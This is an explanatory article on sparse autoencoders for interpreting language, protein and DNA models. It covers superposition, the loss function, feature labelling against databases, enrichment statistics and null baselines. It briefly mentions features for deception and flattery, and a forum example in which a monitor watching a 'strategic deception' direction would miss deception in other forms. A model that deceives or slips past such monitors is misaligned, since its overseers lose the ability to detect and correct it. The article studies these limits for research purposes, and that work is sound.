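# What Sparse Autoencoder Features Reveal About a Model's Domain Knowledge

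## What a sparse autoencoder does, and four things "the model knows this" can mean

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret, called features. In a language model, one feature may respond to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another to computer code with a security hole. In models trained on protein sequences or medical text, researchers look for features that respond to a kind of binding site or to a disease. Whether such a feature shows that the model knows about the bridge, the binding site or the disease depends on how the method produces features and on what "knows" means, and the word can mean at least four things.

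### Activations, neurons and directions

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, networks that process their input in a stack of layers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, such as word pieces or amino acids, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the sequence. Each layer takes this list as input, adds something to it and passes the sum to the next layer. The running sum is called the residual stream, and autoencoders are often trained on it.

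An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. The simplest way to interpret it would be to read the numbers one at a time. When each number passes separately through a nonlinear function, the units that produce the numbers are called neurons. Some neurons are easy to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves. Such neurons are rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic, and it is hard to tell from its value what a given input contains.

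The alternative is to read combinations of numbers. A direction is a list with as many entries as the activation, scaled so that its length as a vector is one. The dot product of the two (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) measures how far the activation extends in that direction. In older work on word vectors, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" led to a point near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. Elhage and colleagues give a mechanical reason to expect such directions. A neuron in the next layer begins by computing a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so a concept that lies along a direction is available to it in a single step. Treating concepts as directions is an approximation that some concepts do not fit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), mentions days and months, which one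 group found arranged in a circle.

A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to keep track of far more concepts than its few thousand dimensions. But the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them these overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

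Overlapping concepts interfere mostly when they occur together, so rarer concepts interfere less often. Shi and colleagues work out the smallest possible case, in which two concepts share a single number. The network adds 1 for the first concept and subtracts 1 for the second. A positive total means the first is present and a negative total means the second is, so the scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each concept appears independently on one input in a hundred, that happens on one input in ten thousand. Recovering the concepts from that number requires a nonlinear step, though, because any purely linear formula leaves half the variance of each concept unexplained, however rare the concepts are.

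If models use superposition, their neurons are polysemantic because there are more concept directions than neurons and every neuron takes part in many of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition is still a hypothesis for large models. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) measured little of it in small networks trained on algorithmic tasks in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*.

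### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, reading it means finding the list and identifying which few directions make up each activation. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning, and neuroscientists applied it to natural images in the 1990s. A sparse autoencoder does sparse dictionary learning approximately, with little computation, in two steps.

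The encoder turns an activation x into one number per feature:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned list of weights, bᵢ a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values by zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those numbers:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

Each dᵢ is a learned direction in activation space, and c is a constant. A feature is one unit i of this small network, with its activation value fᵢ(x) and its direction dᵢ. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. The researcher chooses the number of features F, which is normally much larger than the number of dimensions.

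Training adjusts all the weights to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a very large sample of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + … + f_F(x)‖d_F‖)

The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features do not reproduce, and the loss includes its squared length. The rest of the loss is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most feature values to zero. The researcher sets λ to balance the two terms. The penalty does not count active features directly because small changes in the weights leave that count unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower it without changing the reconstruction, by making every feature value tiny and every direction long.

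The formula doesn't include labels, what a feature means, or how the larger model later uses the activation. Researchers name a feature afterwards by collecting the inputs that activate it and choosing a domain concept that fits them. In automated interpretation, a language model writes the description instead, and a score measures how well that description predicts when the feature activates. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation is hard because nobody has a list of the true features to compare with.

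The penalty also has a side effect. It charges for the size of a feature value as well as for its presence, so training settles on values that are too low, a fault known as shrinkage. Several later designs decide in some other way which features may be active:

- A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each activation and sets the rest to zero.
- A BatchTopK autoencoder keeps the largest outputs across a whole batch of activations, k per activation on average, so that a complicated input can have more active features than a simple one.
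- A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each feature its own learned threshold, passes values above the threshold unchanged and sets everything below it to zero.

Researchers usually report three statistics for a trained autoencoder. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, calculated as one minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. The average number of active features per token, often written L0, measures sparsity. The third statistic is the share of dead features, which never, or almost never, fire over a large sample of text, so a dictionary with many of them is effectively smaller than its nominal size.

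### A worked example in two dimensions

A case small enough to check by hand shows what the encoder can miss. Take a plane and three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Suppose a model represents three concepts in two dimensions, using unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. Suppose also that the autoencoder's dictionary is perfect, containing exactly these three directions. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and sets negative results to zero.

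If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, the activation is 2d₁ = (2, 0). The dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2d₁, which matches the activation exactly even though three concepts share two dimensions.

If we add the second concept with strength 1, the activation becomes 2d₁ + 1d₂ = (1.5, 0.87). Its dot products with d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 2 − 1/2 = 1.5, −1 + 1 = 0 and −1 − 1/2 = −1.5, so the code is (1.5, 0, 0). The code gives the first concept a strength of 1.5 instead of 2 and misses the second. The squared reconstruction error is 0.75 and the activation's squared length is 3, so the reconstruction captures 75% of the squared length. That would look respectable, but the figure doesn't show that the second concept is missing.

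The code (2, 1, 0) rebuilds the activation exactly. So does (3, 2, 1), because the three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount of each changes nothing. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle, with red, green and blue as the concepts, and shows that the ambiguity disappears if a code may use at most two of the directions. Only (2, 1, 0) meets that limit, and a program that searched for sparse codes would find it.

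Better encoder weights would not fix this error, because the encoder has only one weighted sum of the two coordinates for each feature. Calculating the exact amount of the first concept requires one weighted sum when the second concept is also present and a different one when the third is.

Bricken and colleagues chose this simple encoder partly because it can handle billions of activations, for which an exact search would be far too slow. They also worried that a stronger method could extract things from the activations that the network itself cannot read, since the network's layers, like the encoder, compute weighted sums followed by a nonlinearity. The argument is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that a later group adopted it without testing it. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two directions usually overlap far less than in this triangle, but many more directions compete,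 and in some tests on synthetic data autoencoders recovered only a minority of the known directions.

A feature that stays at zero is weak evidence that its concept is absent. In the example, the second concept had its own direction and the dictionary contained it, but the feature's activation was still zero.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2023, starting with very small ones. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. The team studied one with 4,096 in detail and found its features far easier to describe than the neurons. Hoagy Cunningham's group developed the same method independently and published at about the same time.

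*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) tested whether these results would hold in a widely used model by applying the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The three trained dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One feature fired most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder had been trained only on activations from text. Others responded to security flaws in code, to flattery and to deception.

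In the same experiment, about 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left some 12 million live features out of 34 million. A team at OpenAI had a smaller share of dead features that year with a TopK autoencoder of 16 million features on GPT-4. According to Shi and colleagues, up to 90% of features died in very wide dictionaries without countermeasures, and the team reduced this to 7%. It initialized each encoder as the transpose of its decoder and trained dead features to fit the remaining reconstruction error. These totals don't measure how many concepts a model has, because the researcher chooses the dictionary size in advance and several features may overlap in what they represent.

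Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring much from the existence of a feature. They wrote that knowing about lies differs from being capable of lying, and that both differ from actually lying. The warning applies equally to features for proteins and diseases.

### Four claims

"The model knows this" can stand for any of four claims, and each calls for its own kind of test.

1. Presence: the information is in the activations. The test is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled concept, which has to beat a guess made without them.
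2. Own direction: the model gives the information a direction of its own. The test is whether separate training runs find the same direction, with a feature that fires on the concept and on little else, while a null baseline (the same analysis run on something that should contain no learned knowledge, such as a random network) finds nothing comparable.
3. Use: the model's output depends on that direction. The test is an intervention, either ablation, which removes the feature's contribution from the activation, or steering, which adds more of its direction, followed by a measurement of how the output changes.
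4. Truth: what the model uses matches the real rules of the domain. The test is a comparison with facts established outside the model, such as laboratory results or patient outcomes.

Presence is the easiest claim to establish and the easiest to overrate. A network might have one direction for Paris, one for Lyon and one for Marseille, but none for French cities in general. A probe for "French city" can still score very well by adding the three together. Shi and colleagues note that a probe can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights. A poor score does not prove that a concept is absent. In the case where two concepts share one number, a linear probe explains only half the variance of a concept that a nonlinear method recovers almost perfectly.

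A sparse autoencoder produces directions whatever it is trained on, so finding a direction for a concept doesn't establish that the model has its own direction for it. The training loss rewards sparse reconstruction, and many dictionaries may achieve this about equally well. Barez and colleagues recommend treating a set of features as one workable decomposition among several, and they report that often fewer than half the features stay the same when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. A well-named feature in one dictionary is therefore a hypothesis about the model's own directions.

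In 2023, Bricken and colleagues listed two separate goals: showing that a network has learned a property of the data, and showing that it is using that property on a specific example. Shi and colleagues recount a result on single neurons that illustrates the difference. Researchers found neurons that detect French text in language models of different sizes. Removing one such neuron raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, so the larger model relied on its French neuron much less.

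Evidence of use also varies in strength. Barez and colleagues ask whether removing a feature removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether the effect stays within the concept the feature is supposed to represent. A feature can pass one of these checks and fail another. The most demanding standard is faithfulness, or how closely a description of a network matches the network's computation. A faithful description must predict the effects of changes that were not used to develop it.

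Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The first two concern whether the information is present: that it is encoded, and that a given kind of decoder can read it accurately. The third is that the direction itself has been recovered. The last three concern behaviour: that the model still works when the reconstruction replaces the activation, that interventions change the output through the claimed pathway, and that the whole account is faithful. They do not assume that meeting one level implies meeting those below it. For instance, a substitute can preserve a model's behaviour while computing it in a different way.

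All six levels describe the network, and none of them covers whether what it has learned is true. Someone who wants to learn biology from a protein model, or to rely on a medical one, needs to know that, and it takes different evidence. Testing whether a concept has its own direction and whether the model uses it requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. Someone with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, but can still check the answers against real-world evidence. Correct answers don't show which rule produced them, so a claim about the rule needs both kinds of evidence. Suppose that a model trained on web text has a clean direction for a certain side effect of a drug. The direction appears in every training run, and ablating it changes what the model tells patients. The side effect may still be a rumour from a forum in the training data, and checking that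 requires evidence about the drug itself.

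## How features are matched to the concepts of a domain

Researchers can name a feature after training by scoring it against expert-annotated data, by testing whether the inputs that activate it most strongly belong to some database category unusually often, or by asking a language model to describe those inputs. Much of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from protein and DNA models. Biologists have spent decades annotating proteins and genomes, so other people can check a feature's label against those annotations.

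### Scoring a feature against expert annotations

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists call each position in the chain a residue. Databases record which residues belong to a binding site, for example, or to a domain, a section of the chain that folds and works as a unit. This gives every residue a yes-or-no label for each concept. A feature has a numerical activation at every residue, so the researcher picks a threshold, treats the feature as "on" above it, and compares the resulting on-or-off values with the concept's labels.

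Precision is the share of the feature's "on" residues that carry the annotation. Recall is the share of annotated residues where the feature is on. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 equals 1 only when precision and recall are both 1, and it is low when either is low. For example, a precision of 1 with a recall of 0.01 gives an F1 of 0.02.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied this to ESM-2, a language model that learns by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They used a small version with six layers and 320 numbers per activation, and trained autoencoders with 10,240 features on each layer. They compared every feature with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein records, at five thresholds. Some of the resulting scores, about 22 million per layer, will be high by chance, so they picked the pairs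 with an F1 above 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and counted only those that scored above 0.5 again on another 25,000.

Simon and Zou also changed the definition of recall. One of their features fires on two conserved positions in a domain called tyrosine recombinase and nowhere else in the test set, so its precision is perfect. But the domain is hundreds of residues long, so the feature's recall is 0.011 and its F1 is about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted the share of *domains* in which a feature fires correctly at least once, which raises this feature's recall to 1. The change makes sense for finding features that detect a domain, but the domain's name then describes more than the feature picks out. An F1 of 1 here means that the feature reliably finds two positions typical of the domain, not that it marks where the domain begins or ends.

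In the best layer, 2,548 features passed. The features of a single layer covered up to 143 concepts. When Simon and Zou ran the same test on the 320 individual numbers in the activation, which they call neurons, at most 46 passed, covering 15 concepts. They take the difference as strong evidence of superposition. The raw counts exaggerate the difference because the dictionary has 32 times as many units. As proportions, 25% of the features passed, compared with 14% of the neurons. The increase from 15 concepts to 143 is stronger evidence, although a larger set of units also gives each concept more chances of a good match. Simon and Zou repeated the analysis on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. No feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds matched single amino acids, so features from even a random network can score well on concepts that simple.

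*RumiFold* (2026) builds a control into the labelling rule. RumiFold is a language model that predicts how proteins fold and answers questions about what they do. The researchers tested 16,384 features against 562 residue-level concepts and 8,714 protein-level ones, such as families and enzyme classes, on 100,000 proteins. To receive a label, a feature had to predict the concept better than an equally large untrained dictionary did on proteins set aside for testing. By this rule, 13.7% of the features received a label, compared with 1.1% in the untrained dictionary, so even a strict rule lets some accidental labels through.

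### Family detectors and general properties

A feature can match "binding site" because it responds to something binding sites have in common, or because it recognizes a few protein families and fires at the right spot in each. Both kinds of feature may have the same F1 score. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found both generic and family-specific features in the residual stream of ESM-2. Their preprint, *Interpreting features in protein language models using sparse autoencoders* (2025), reports that many features activate highly only on particular families. Probes on the features also picked up known sequence patterns behind more general properties, such as a protein's heat tolerance and its location in the cell.

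In *RumiFold*, most of the labelled features recognize a family or domain and fire at only a few positions in each protein that belongs to it. Roughly 1% respond to one kind of residue instead. One of these fires on the histidines that bind ubiquinone, with an F1 of 0.96, and another fires on cysteines that form disulfide bonds, with an F1 of 0.75. This proportion matters for judging what the model knows, because a model that had memorized the conserved residues of 500 families could correctly locate every binding site in them and still be no help with a new family.

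Features with the same label can also differ in breadth. Simon and Zou found three neighbouring features that all matched one type of barrel-shaped protein, the TonB-dependent receptor, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first is specific to that receptor. The other two respond to barrel structures in general, so they score lower when matched to this narrower concept.

### Features in DNA models

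Evo 2 is a DNA language model from the Arc Institute, a research organization. *Interpreting Evo 2*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes training BatchTopK autoencoders on the model's layer 26. The autoencoder for the 7-billion-parameter version turns 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features, according to *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026). Goodfire compared the features with established biological concepts on a large scale. The Arc Institute's online *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* shows features of the Evo models across 100 bacterial genomes and ranks the features by how accurately they classify known concepts, and many have very high F1 scores.

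A ranking like this puts the best examples first, and one of them gave more mixed results in an outside test. Feature 19746 of Evo 2 responds to prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterial genome. The *LAMBDA* benchmark used it as a prophage detector on new genomes. In some genomes it fired cleanly in the right regions, but in others it produced a noisy background or fired on something else. With its signal grouped into regions, it had an average Matthews correlation (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) of 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2. That is a good result for a single feature that the autoencoder learned without labeled prophages. But someone who had seen only the genomes where it fired cleanly would trust the feature's label too much.

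*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested features against a fixed benchmark of human genome annotations instead of selected examples. Evo 2 features were more interpretable than the raw activations in 42 of 55 concept evaluations, and in 26 of these F1 was above 0.7. Training the autoencoder on several species and on longer stretches of DNA made the features match the human annotations better, even though Evo 2 itself stayed the same. So if no feature matches a concept, the cause may be the autoencoder's training data rather than the model.

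### Testing the strongest inputs for enrichment

Sometimes the researcher has only lists, such as the genes that take part in a biological pathway, and no label for each position. They then collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and use an enrichment test to check whether one category appears among them more often than chance would explain.

Suppose that a feature's 20 strongest genes include 6 from a pathway that holds 5% of all genes. A random list of 20 would contain one on average. The probability of getting 6 or more is the sum of the binomial terms from 6 to 20:

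P = Σ C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00033

That probability is about 3 in 10,000, which would look convincing in a single test, but a dictionary of 4,608 features and a database of 1,000 pathways make 4,608,000 pairs to test. If every pathway were this size, about 1,500 pairs would reach 6 out of 20 by luck. A researcher could therefore find many convincing features in a model that had learned nothing about pathways.

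The usual remedy is to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of reported hits that are false. For each possible probability cutoff, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure divides the number of hits expected by luck by the number found. It keeps the loosest cutoff at which this ratio is no higher than a chosen limit, often 5%. If 3,000 pairs reached 6 out of 20, about half would be luck, so the cutoff would have to be stricter.

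| Genes in the pathway, out of 20 | Chance in one test | Expected by luck in 4.6 million tests | Hits needed for a 5% false-discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 3.3 in 10,000 | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| 7 or more | 3.4 in 100,000 | 156 | 3,100 |
| 8 or more | 2.9 in 1 million | 13 | 260 |

The calculations above rely on the probability of a chance hit in a single test, which is too low when genes are correlated. Genes in a pathway tend to be active together, so a feature that picks up one will often pick up its partners. If the 20 genes were really ten pairs, and the two genes in each pair always appeared together and belonged to the same pathways, getting six genes from one pathway would require only three lucky draws out of ten. The probability would rise about 35-fold, to 1.15%, and chance would produce about 53,000 hits instead of 1,500. The correction can't fix this, because it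 starts from probabilities that are already too small.

Correlation between tests is a second problem, even when each probability is right. Pathways share genes and features overlap, so false hits occur in clusters. The procedure limits only the average share of false hits over many studies, and the share in any one study may be far above 5%. A stricter version keeps that limit under any pattern of correlation, but with this many tests it makes the cutoffs about 16 times stricter and discards many real associations.

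It helps to resample the data in independent units. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structure. Because residues within a protein depend on one another, they drew whole proteins at random when they calculated the uncertainty of each enrichment.

Their results also show that a feature's measured enrichment depends heavily on the comparison group. One feature fires on the histidine in a three-residue motif found in kinases, a large group of enzymes. Compared with all residues, its firing is enriched 4,516-fold for the motif. But the feature fires only on histidines, so most of that enrichment comes from recognizing histidine. Among histidines alone, the enrichment is 114-fold, which is still very strong and shows how well the feature distinguishes the motif's histidine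 from others.

### Descriptions written by language models

Automated interpretation uses a language model to describe features without a predefined list of concepts. *Glyph* (2026), which applies this method to clinical data, shows the model 20 patient samples that activate a feature strongly and 20 with little or no activation. The second group keeps the model from describing something that most patients share. The model writes one sentence on what characterizes the first group. A language model then receives that sentence with a shuffled set of samples, half of which activate the feature strongly, and has to identify which ones do. The test includes held-out samples to check that the description generalizes.

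Simon and Zou used a version of this because Swiss-Prot annotations matched fewer than 20% of their features across the layers. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each of 1,200 features from a range of proteins, some that activated it strongly and some that didn't activate it at all. Claude then used its description and a new protein's database record to predict the feature's maximum activation in that protein. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72. Features that matched Swiss-Prot well were hardly easier to describe than the rest. However, Simon and Zou excluded features with too few strongly activating proteins, and predicting one number per protein doesn't test whether the description identifies the right residues.

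The nonprofit Biohub (2026) applied the same approach to an entire dictionary. It trained ESMC, a successor to ESM-2, on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. The autoencoder it studied most closely reads layer 60 of the 6-billion-parameter version and has 16,384 features, 64 of them active at each residue. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* reports that language-model agents described every feature by relating it to known biology in protein databases. Yoo's lecture slides, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, add that the agents were copies of GPT-5, which started from the Swiss-Prot proteins that most activate a feature and checked their hypotheses on held-out data. Biohub then built the ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins. The map places proteins near each other when their features are similar, which can connect proteins whose sequences have diverged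 widely, according to Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas*.

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has. Biohub chose 16,384 for this one, and its model card, *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, lists others for the same layer with 8,192 to 131,072 features. According to the card, a small dictionary may have one feature for all metal-binding sites where a larger one has separate features for zinc fingers and calcium-binding loops. A description for every feature is also a much weaker result than a tested label for every feature. When the *RumiFold* researchers trained their own autoencoder of the same size on ESMC activations, 21.3% of its features passed their labelling rule. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 100% of Biohub's features that have descriptions, since a description may be accurate without matching any database entry, but the gap is a reason to ask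 how well each description did on held-out proteins.

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, trained a simple classifier on the features to sort microbial enzymes into 161 classes. Using only which features were active, it was right 78.9% of the time, close to the 80.5% of a standard search for similar sequences. They also left a whole class out of training and had the classifier predict only the broad type of reaction for enzymes in that class. It got 47.7% right, compared with 26.6% for a classifier that used short sequence fragments and 14.3% for guessing, which suggests that some of the information in the features applies to unfamiliar classes. The most informative features for each reaction type had fitting descriptions. For hydrolases, for example, one described a catalytic arrangement typical of those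 enzymes. But the classifier's accuracy isn't evidence that the descriptions are correct, because it uses only the activation values and would be just as accurate if the descriptions were shuffled among the features.

### How far to trust an automated label

Jedryszek and Crook tested separately whether a feature's examples have anything in common and whether the description of them is true. To test the first, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 five short stretches of protein with certain residues marked. In four, the marks showed where a feature fires, and Claude had to find the fifth, an intruder taken from elsewhere. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and a feature passed if Claude was right in at least half its trials. Of 141 features from one layer of Boltz-1, 17 passed.

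The 5,640 requests cost $28.76, or $1.69 per passing feature. Judging all 2,048 features in the dictionary would cost about $420, which is affordable for one layer, but doing this for all 48 layers in that part of Boltz-1 would cost around $20,000. Testing only the features that reappeared when researchers retrained the autoencoder reduced the cost to $0.33 per passing feature, not counting the extra training. But this filter kept only 9 of the 17 passing features and removed four of the five that marked functional sites.

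The result also depended on parts of the setup unrelated to Boltz-1. When Jedryszek and Crook limited Claude's answers to 16 tokens, it scored 17% on twenty features that they already knew detected single amino acids. With 512 tokens, it scored 97%. Without these known features, the 17% score would have looked like proof that the features were uninterpretable.

A more serious problem is that Claude may have been judging by which amino acids were marked. A simple rule that used only this information was right in 36.3% of trials, slightly better than Claude's 34.3%, and 16 of the 17 features also passed with the rule as judge. In the 150 trials where the intruder's most common marked amino acid was the same as in the real examples, Claude did no better than guessing. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a feature responds to structure or function.

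Each of the 17 feature descriptions named an amino acid, and all but one added a context, such as a binding site. The amino acid was right for all 17 features, as expected, since the model that wrote the descriptions had the marked residues in its input. The context was right for 11 of the 16 features that had one. One of the failures was a feature described as detecting proline at structural boundaries, but it fires on 86.5% of all prolines, wherever they are.

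Human experts may be stricter than a language model. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and a panel of three psychologists each judged whether 723 candidate features were valid. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists 138. Both accepted 103, which is about three quarters of the psychologists' selection but just over a third of the model's.

### What a correct label leaves out

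Most labels are based on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, but weaker activations can occur on different kinds of input. One of Jedryszek and Crook's features fires mainly on the amino acid glutamine when it is strongly active, and its description as runs of glutamine in disordered regions passed their check. At 15% of its maximum activation, only 8% of its firing is on glutamine. The autoencoder also uses these weaker values to rebuild activations, but the label doesn't cover them. A single label is also incomplete when a feature mixes several concepts. Liu, Lei and colleagues, who developed an alternative autoencoder called ProtSAE, say this often happens in protein models.

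Databases contain only what biologists have already studied and recorded. Simon and Zou found a protein in which a feature for a motif called the Nudix box fired strongly, although Swiss-Prot listed no such motif there. A second database confirmed that the protein has one, so the scoring had counted a correct detection as an error. Because missing labels can lower scores in this way, the *RumiFold* researchers treat their label scores as lower bounds. A feature with no label is harder to judge. It may respond to something biologists haven't discovered, to something known that nobody entered in the database, or to nothing coherent, and a low F1 score doesn't distinguish among these possibilities.

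Even a label that is right at every activation level describes only the inputs on which a feature fires. It doesn't show whether the model uses the feature, and Jedryszek and Crook leave that question open for the features they labelled in Boltz-1. Simon and Zou intervened on three ESM-2 features that fire on the glycines in collagen-like repeats, where every third residue is glycine, and on three that fire on glycine in general. They took a short sequence with one visible glycine and a hidden residue three places further on, and raised the features' values only at the visible glycine. The repeat features made ESM-2 more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position too. The general glycine features affected only the visible glycine's position, although two of the three had F1 scores of 0.99 or higher.

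## Whether the features come from the model, the data or the method

A feature can have an accurate label and still reveal nothing that the network learned. Text and genomes have structure, and an autoencoder can find it in the activations of any network that preserves some of it. For example, an untrained language model assigns each token a random list of numbers. The list for "Paris" is the same every time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that fires only on "Paris". Automated interpretation would describe this feature correctly and give it a high score, although the model has learned nothing about Paris.

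The same problem can arise with a trained model. A forum post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...*, describes a hypothetical model trained on text without Wikipedia, and an autoencoder trained on that model's activations on texts that include Wikipedia. The autoencoder will probably have a feature for Wikipedia's citation format, because such a feature helps to compress those activations, even though the model never learned a dedicated direction for it. In another of the post's examples, a model plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk, and the autoencoder finds a feature for "strategic deception". The model might be using a broader representation of power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in these games happen to cluster in one direction. Someone monitoring that direction would miss deception that took a different form elsewhere.

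A feature may reflect structure in the input data that almost any network would pass on, or something the model learned in training. It may also come from the method, because a large dictionary and a lenient score can produce good matches almost anywhere. Null baselines help separate these possibilities by randomizing one part of the process and leaving the rest unchanged.

| Baseline | What it randomizes | What it keeps | What a clearly better result supports |
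|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The model's weights | The inputs and the architecture | Training the model contributed to the result |
| Noise instead of token embeddings | The inputs | The trained weights | The result depends on structure in the inputs |
| Frozen autoencoder | The autoencoder's directions or its encoder | The trained model and the inputs | Learning those parts of the autoencoder contributed |
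| Knockoff features | Each feature's link to the labels | The correlations among features | The feature adds information about the label |

A feature can beat one of these baselines but not another. For example, a "Paris" feature from an untrained network would easily beat the noise baseline.

### Autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first used the model's weights from before training. The second replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent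 tokens at the input. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh noise at every position, so a word never had the same embedding twice.

A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. It was then given texts with certain tokens marked and judged from each description whether the feature fires on those tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Explained variance was also often similar between the trained and random versions. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, which fits Bricken and colleagues' 2023 finding that automated scores separated trained from random weights in a one-layer transformer. The gap narrowed as the models grew, so the one-layer result did not reliably predict results for larger models.

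Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the features when they measured how widely each one's activation was spread over different tokens. At every layer of the random networks, features tended to fire on one token or a handful. In the trained models, the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. The automated score did not capture this difference because a feature that fires on a single word is easy to describe.

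One reply on behalf of autoencoders is that random networks preserve the structure of their inputs, so the features found there are not inventions. The algebra supports this for a single layer. Suppose that an input x is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

If an input is a sparse combination of directions, Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz. The directions change from D to WD, but the sparse code z stays the same, so an autoencoder can look for it in the output as well as in the input. Random networks may also add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network with a ReLU, the outputs were easier to encode sparsely than the inputs. They leave open which of these effects explains their main result.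 Under either explanation, the autoencoder isn't making features up, but a well-described feature may belong to the text and not to anything the model learned.

Another reply is that similar average scores for trained and random networks don't make every feature an artefact. Heap and colleagues agree, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. But this reply defends a particular feature only if that feature passes a test that features from random networks fail. A high description score is not enough, because features from random networks can get one too.

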